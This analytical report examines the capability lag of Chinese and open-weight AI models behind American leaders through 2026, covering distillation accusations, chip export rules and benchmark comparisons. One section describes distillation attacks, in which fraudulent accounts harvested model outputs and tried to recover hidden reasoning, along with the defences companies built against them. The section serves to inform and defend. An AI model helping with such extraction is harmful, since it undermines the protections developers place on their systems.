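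On 22 July, days after the announcement, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Kratsios said the government had information about Moonshot's use of Fable in developing K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials were finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones, and had threatened sanctions.

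Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, telling the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company released K3's parameters and a detailed technical report on 27 July. Other developers could therefore examine the new architecture, but a good architecture doesn't rule out distillation.

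Some researchers also doubted that copying was the main explanation. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind said the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder). *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts thought K3 launched too soon after Fable for Fable to be the main source of its abilities.

But Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, targeting skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's account is more specific than Kratsios's public statement, but Anthropic is a competitor of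 Moonshot.

Moonshot and its accusers could both be partly right. Claude's outputs may have improved K3's later training, but Moonshot still had to pretrain a very large base model. If methods across the field improved about fourfold a year, as Amodei thought, Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency gain would not by itself have brought it closer to the leaders. More compute, better RL and better data probably helped, and some of that data may have come from other companies' models.

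The claim about chips matters at least as much as the claim about copying. If Moonshot trained K3 on a large number of GB300s, the model shows what a small, talented company can do with some of the best hardware available, and is much weaker evidence that good methods can make up for a shortage of compute.

### Leaders protect their reasoning

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI had hidden its models' raw chains of thought since o1-preview. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) says these traces are especially valuable for training because they can contain information missing from the final answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillation.

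Hiding a closed model's reasoning makes distillation less effective, because a final answer alone doesn't show another model how to reach it or when to go back and check. DeepSeek's work shows how much the reasoning can help, since a few thousand readable examples of it greatly improved R1's base model before any RL. Distillation is still possible when the reasoning is hidden, because customers can see the model's answers and what it does with its tools.

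Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data collected by distillers by about 90% to 99%. The company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning and trained a system to detect attempts to extract it. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the detection system wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use. Anthropic said it had given up significant revenue by turning distillers away.

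OpenAI reported a larger improvement in an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

Both companies were judging their own defenses. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so any it missed would make its results look better. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Cutting that number by 90% to 99% would still leave about 2 million to 20 million exchanges, while DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to distill R1. The comparison is rough, because one agent task can take many exchanges and the remaining exchanges may not include the reasoning.

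### The rule on rented chips

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still use such chips in other countries, as Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) pointed out within days of R1's release. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

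The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. The rule applies when the total computing power that such customers can use at one data center, or at several that work together as a unit, exceeds 12 million on an official measure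 of processing performance.

That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so a run of that size would be within the limit. But training a new flagship model within the limit would be slow. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 chips would take about five months to repeat V3's pretraining and about 12 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

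The rule does not stop all rentals at once, because data centers that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS will decide each case separately. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

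### The first delays

Reuters gives the clearest account of the effects, but it relies on unnamed sources. The report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, says that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source said that better protection against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

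Another source said Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. According to the source, Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, because it could not find enough in China. The source thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

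A longer wait between releases increases a developer's average lag, even if each new model is no further behind the leaders at release. Suppose every Moonshot flagship matches what the leaders had six months before its release. With a new flagship every six months, the lag grows from six months to 12 before the next release and averages nine. With one every 12 months, it grows from six months to 18 and averages 12. Smaller updates between flagships would reduce both averages.

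Reuters also reported that distillation defenses had slowed Moonshot down. One source said the company had started distilling models from Google and Meta because collecting data from Anthropic and OpenAI was getting harder. If so, distillation was still important to Moonshot's work in late 2026, whatever its role in K3. It would also mean that one leader's defenses slow a follower less when other developers leave comparable models less protected.

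The two restrictions probably affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation defenses would have an effect sooner, because they make it harder to improve an existing model between major releases. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. GLM-5.5 doesn't fit this division neatly, since it is a flagship and was already late a week after the chip rule took effect. In early December, most of the rule's expected effects were still forecasts.

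Chinese developers differ in how much they depend on foreign data centers. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than others, while some developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek is also moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's open-source alternative.

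Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware gives 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, about 17 times as many. A developer can connect more of the slower chips, but the chips must then work together without failing throughout a long training run. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can do this at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

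Brookings argued in January 2025 that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in November on an existing base of 750 billion parameters, offers some support for this. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. But better methods also help richer competitors once they are published, as Moonshot's were in its report on K3. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, although using Chinese chips could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

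### Followers that can buy chips freely

The chip rule does not limit Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which can build data centers as large as they can pay for. Hidden reasoning affects them as it affects any other customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, but they have enough chips to do large amounts of RL themselves. The delays at Moonshot and Zhipu are therefore weak evidence of whether these companies can keep up.

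Recent results suggest that rich followers can recover from setbacks like Meta's with Llama 4 and Google's with Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to Tom's Hardware, both companies had better models than any Chinese developer by late November. The index behind that comparison had recently changed in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. But Moonshot reportedly chose Google and Meta as new sources of training data, which also suggests that the two companies' models had become strong.

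Small American companies may legally buy or rent all the chips they want, but few can afford to pretrain a large base model. Cursor avoided that cost by starting with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Chinese developers release flagships less often, companies like Cursor will have fewer good open-weight models to build on, unless other developers replace them. There are signs of this replacement among smaller models. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the index Tom's Hardware used, though the Alibaba model had been available for several months.

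## How the gap between developers has moved since January 2025

Meta's recovery and the delays at Moonshot and Zhipu came late in 2026, but Amodei's prediction covers the whole period since R1, so we can now test it against almost two years of scores. The gaps for individual companies, Chinese models and open-weight models have moved differently, so we have to examine each separately.

### Which companies have been in front

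OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months.

A company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own top model with a better one. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI had the top-scoring public model on 596 of the 635 days between those releases, and Google had it on the other 39. Many of these leads were too small to be certain. Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, while Epoch's range for each score is about six points wide.

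The next table shows how many ECI points each developer's best public model was behind the leader's on two dates. It covers the nine developers that had reasoning models by June 2025, plus Meta.

| Developer | End of January 2025 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.4 | leader |
| OpenAI | leader | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | no score | 5.2 |
| Google | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Meta | 13.7 | 8.2 |
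| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Alibaba | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| MiniMax | no score | 14.7 |
| Mistral | 13.9 | 20.0 |

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level. The next six companies were within four points of each other, and MiniMax and Mistral were far behind. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap is about seven months of progress.

The order of the six companies in the middle didn't match their resources. Moonshot, a much smaller company, was ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alibaba passed the same three companies two days into August, when its Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, six points behind Fable 5. Google was behind partly because its Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late.

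Companies with similar index scores can differ widely on long projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also reached about 21%, so the gap between Anthropic's two models was about as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's model. OpenAI had just replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked second on its own index.

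Surge AI's *DAYJOB* shows a similar spread on tax work. Agents have to investigate a client's records, find problems the client may have missed and prepare the work. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1.2%. A pass mark this strict turns small differences in reliability into large differences in pass rate. The DeepSeek model is also from its cheaper Flash line, so its result may understate what the company could do.

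### Meta's fall and return

ECI scores can also be used to measure each company's lag in months. A straight line through the frontier's scores since April 2024 rises by about 15 points a year. A company's lag is the time since that line passed the score of its best model, so the lag grows between releases. The table gives the shortest and longest lags up to February 2026. A minus sign means that a new model scored above the line.

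| Developer | Shortest lag in months | Longest lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
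| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

One release can greatly change a company's position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut Anthropic's lag from 7.1 months to 1.2, so Anthropic's best and worst figures fall in the same month. DeepSeek's lag fell over two releases less than four weeks apart. DeepSeek-V3 cut it from 11.9 months to about six, and R1 then cut it to 1.8. The base model therefore accounted for slightly more of the reduction than reinforcement learning did.

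Measured lags also depend on the choice of release date. xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, but Epoch dates it from April, when xAI opened it to outside developers. Using the February date would shorten xAI's longest lag by almost two months.

Meta was close behind the leading developers in 2024. Epoch AI rated its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored only 133.0, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. Meta released nothing better for a year. Its lag reached 19.5 months in February 2026 and more than 21 months by early April.

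On 8 April, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6 and cut its lag behind the frontier to about six months. An updated version in July scored 154.3, but the frontier had advanced faster, leaving Meta more than seven months behind again. By the autumn, Meta had a stronger line of models, including Muse Wonder 1.0, which passed 6% of attempts on Surge AI's tax benchmark, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra.

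Mistral, which has far less money than Meta, has not recovered in the same way. Its Medium 3.5 model, released three weeks after Muse Spark, still scored slightly below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

Meta's return did not advance open-weight models, because Meta kept Muse Spark's parameters private. Meta built the best open-weight models of 2024, but Chinese companies took the lead after Llama 4.

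### Chinese models

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag came before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI dates it to May 2024, when a Chinese model first scored higher than GPT-4.

A series of single models shows what happened afterwards. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that Kimi K3 fell between two earlier American leaders, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from their release dates puts K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The same calculation, with Epoch's scores, gives these lags for earlier Chinese models, each the best from China when it came out:

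| Model | Released | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 to 8.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 to 6.0 |
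| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

No later model was clearly as close as R1. The lag grew unevenly during 2025, reached about seven months in November and then shrank until July 2026. A difference of a month or two between rows means little, but the rise during 2025 and the fall in 2026 are probably real.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar lags in its own tests. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

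By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with models from the two countries trading first place several times, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The index compared percentage scores on benchmarks and did not estimate a lag in months.

### Open-weight models

Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months between January and May 2026. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the earlier figure was more exactly 3.5 months, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch calculated the two averages in slightly different ways.

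The average also includes a period in the summer of 2024 when open-weight models, with Llama 3.1 405B, had no measurable lag. OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened the gap that September.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap was narrowing, but it tested only hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

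AISI relies less on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, but the longer lag they show fits the results from freelance and tax work. AISI also warns that its figures don't show whether open-weight models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two closed models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 was still being compared with earlier models.

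Open-weight models are further behind closed models on tests with unpublished questions. By the spring of 2026, they were roughly eight to ten months behind on eight such benchmarks and four to six months behind on nine public ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Part of the difference between the two sets may come from the testing itself. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, so that the questions don't reach the developer, and these hosts sometimes run the models badly.

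### Kimi K3's rankings in July

Kimi K3's rank depends on the measurement. NDTV reported that within hours of its launch on 16 July 2026, K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks AI models. Artificial Analysis placed it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable on 12.

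These benchmarks covered only part of what models do. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks. None tested long documents, hacking or advanced mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The Decoder reports that K3 was also far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI based its preliminary estimate on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

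The choice of index changes the estimated lag by a factor of three or more. scaling01 puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. If the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, whereas on the ECI trends they would never do so.

scaling01 prefers the ECI because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, while Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand and gives 58% of them to agent tasks and short coding problems. This is a good reason to use the ECI for general capability. For a company that mainly wants help with programming, the Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide.

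### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates, in order of the data they use, are these:

| Date of data | What is compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models with American ones | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| 2026 | Chinese models with American ones | Stanford AI Index | "effectively closed" |
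| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | CAISI | about 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | CAISI | about 6 months |
| June 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, hacking only | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 with American models, ECI | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
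| July 2026 | Kimi K3 with American models, Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the latest leading model that was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark scores. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

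The gap in points supports the longer figure. It averaged eight points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11, and measuring it doesn't require a rule for when one developer has caught up with another. At 15 points a year, eight points take about six and a half months.

Nearly all these estimates are backward-looking, so they don't show how long a follower will need to match the leaders' present models. To forecast that, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is more than twice K3's backward-looking lag.

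The forecast gap is also uncertain because it depends on where counting starts. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and counting from then would make the gap longer.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind by CAISI's measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, puts the same model only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap it has recorded. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how this can happen:

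| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

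The last two tests show a large gap between the models, but the first two have become too easy to separate them, so an average that gave the first two much weight would show almost no gap. Stanford's comparison of percentages could have the same problem.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers can also make the gap look smaller by training for well-known tests. Zhipu said that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model could match models like Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. If so, Zhipu was less than three weeks behind Anthropic in this kind of work. But on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

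CAISI's figures are weaker evidence of training for public tests than they first appear. Odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are a fair way to compare gaps on an easy test and a hard one. Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both the public SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench, so GLM-5.2 did no worse relative to Opus 4.8 when the questions were secret. It did much worse relative to GPT-5.5, whose odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one, but GPT-5.5 may simply have been unusually good at rewriting software.

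American companies train for benchmarks too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls mild forms of the practice an industry standard and says that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. It describes the scores in Zhipu's announcement as genuine but says that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is probably narrower than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Training for benchmarks distorts the measured gap only to the extent that followers do it more than leaders, which Epoch suspects they do.

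### The wider gap of November 2026

In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a much larger gap. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware said Chinese models were up to nine months behind, whereas Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

The 18-point gap is not comparable with earlier ones. Early in 2026, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 50 on the index and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, a gap of three points. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much later model than GLM-5 but scored lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime. Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

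The change in rankings is better evidence. In July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above the best Chinese model on this index. By November, Google and Meta did too. A new mix of tests can also change rankings, but all four American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, so the gap very probably grew.

Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch reported the same lag in October for the cybersecurity version of its index, so the estimate may describe hacking skills rather than general ability. If so, it should be compared with AISI's figure of four to seven months for the same skills in June, and the increase is small.

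### How the prediction has held up

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the time when several companies could make good reasoning models would soon end. It did end for some companies. Mistral and MiniMax had reasoning models by June 2025, but a year later Mistral's best model was 20 points behind the leader and MiniMax's was 15 points behind. DeepSeek's gap to the leader grew from three points to eight. Two companies led the rest by about five points or more, and no Chinese model has clearly come as close to the frontier as R1 did.

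The timing fits less well. If RL spending had grown as fast as Amodei expected, the leaders would have reached $1 billion between late October 2025 and July 2026, and their advantage should have grown most in those months. Instead, the newest Chinese model went from about seven months behind to about five. The leaders may have spent less than he expected, as Kaplan's figures on training compute suggest, or the extra spending may have given them less of an advantage than he expected.

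Amodei also expected Chinese developers to trail by a year or two. Epoch's measure of their lag last reached a year in 2024, before he made that prediction. The forecast for matching Mythos Preview comes closest to what he expected, since its range includes 12 months. Several American companies were behind Moonshot in July 2026 despite having far more chips, although nobody outside Moonshot knows how much foreign computing power it had used.

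The opposite account, in which the leader's advantage is largest when a method is new and then shrinks, doesn't fully fit either. The gap in reasoning was small within months and then grew during 2025, though Cloutier and colleagues would count the later part of that growth as the start of a new era of agents.

The widening in the autumn of 2026 might be the start of what Amodei predicted, but one season is too short to tell. New limits on distillation and rented chips arrived at about the same time, and they could have widened the gap instead of rising RL costs. The lag also grows with the time between releases. K3 was about five months behind in July, so if no Chinese company had released anything better by late November, the lag would have grown to about nine months.

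A nine-month lag has also shrunk before. On 26 January 2026, no Chinese model had yet matched the ECI score of OpenAI's o3, which was more than nine months old. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 the next day, and by July the lag had fallen to about five months.
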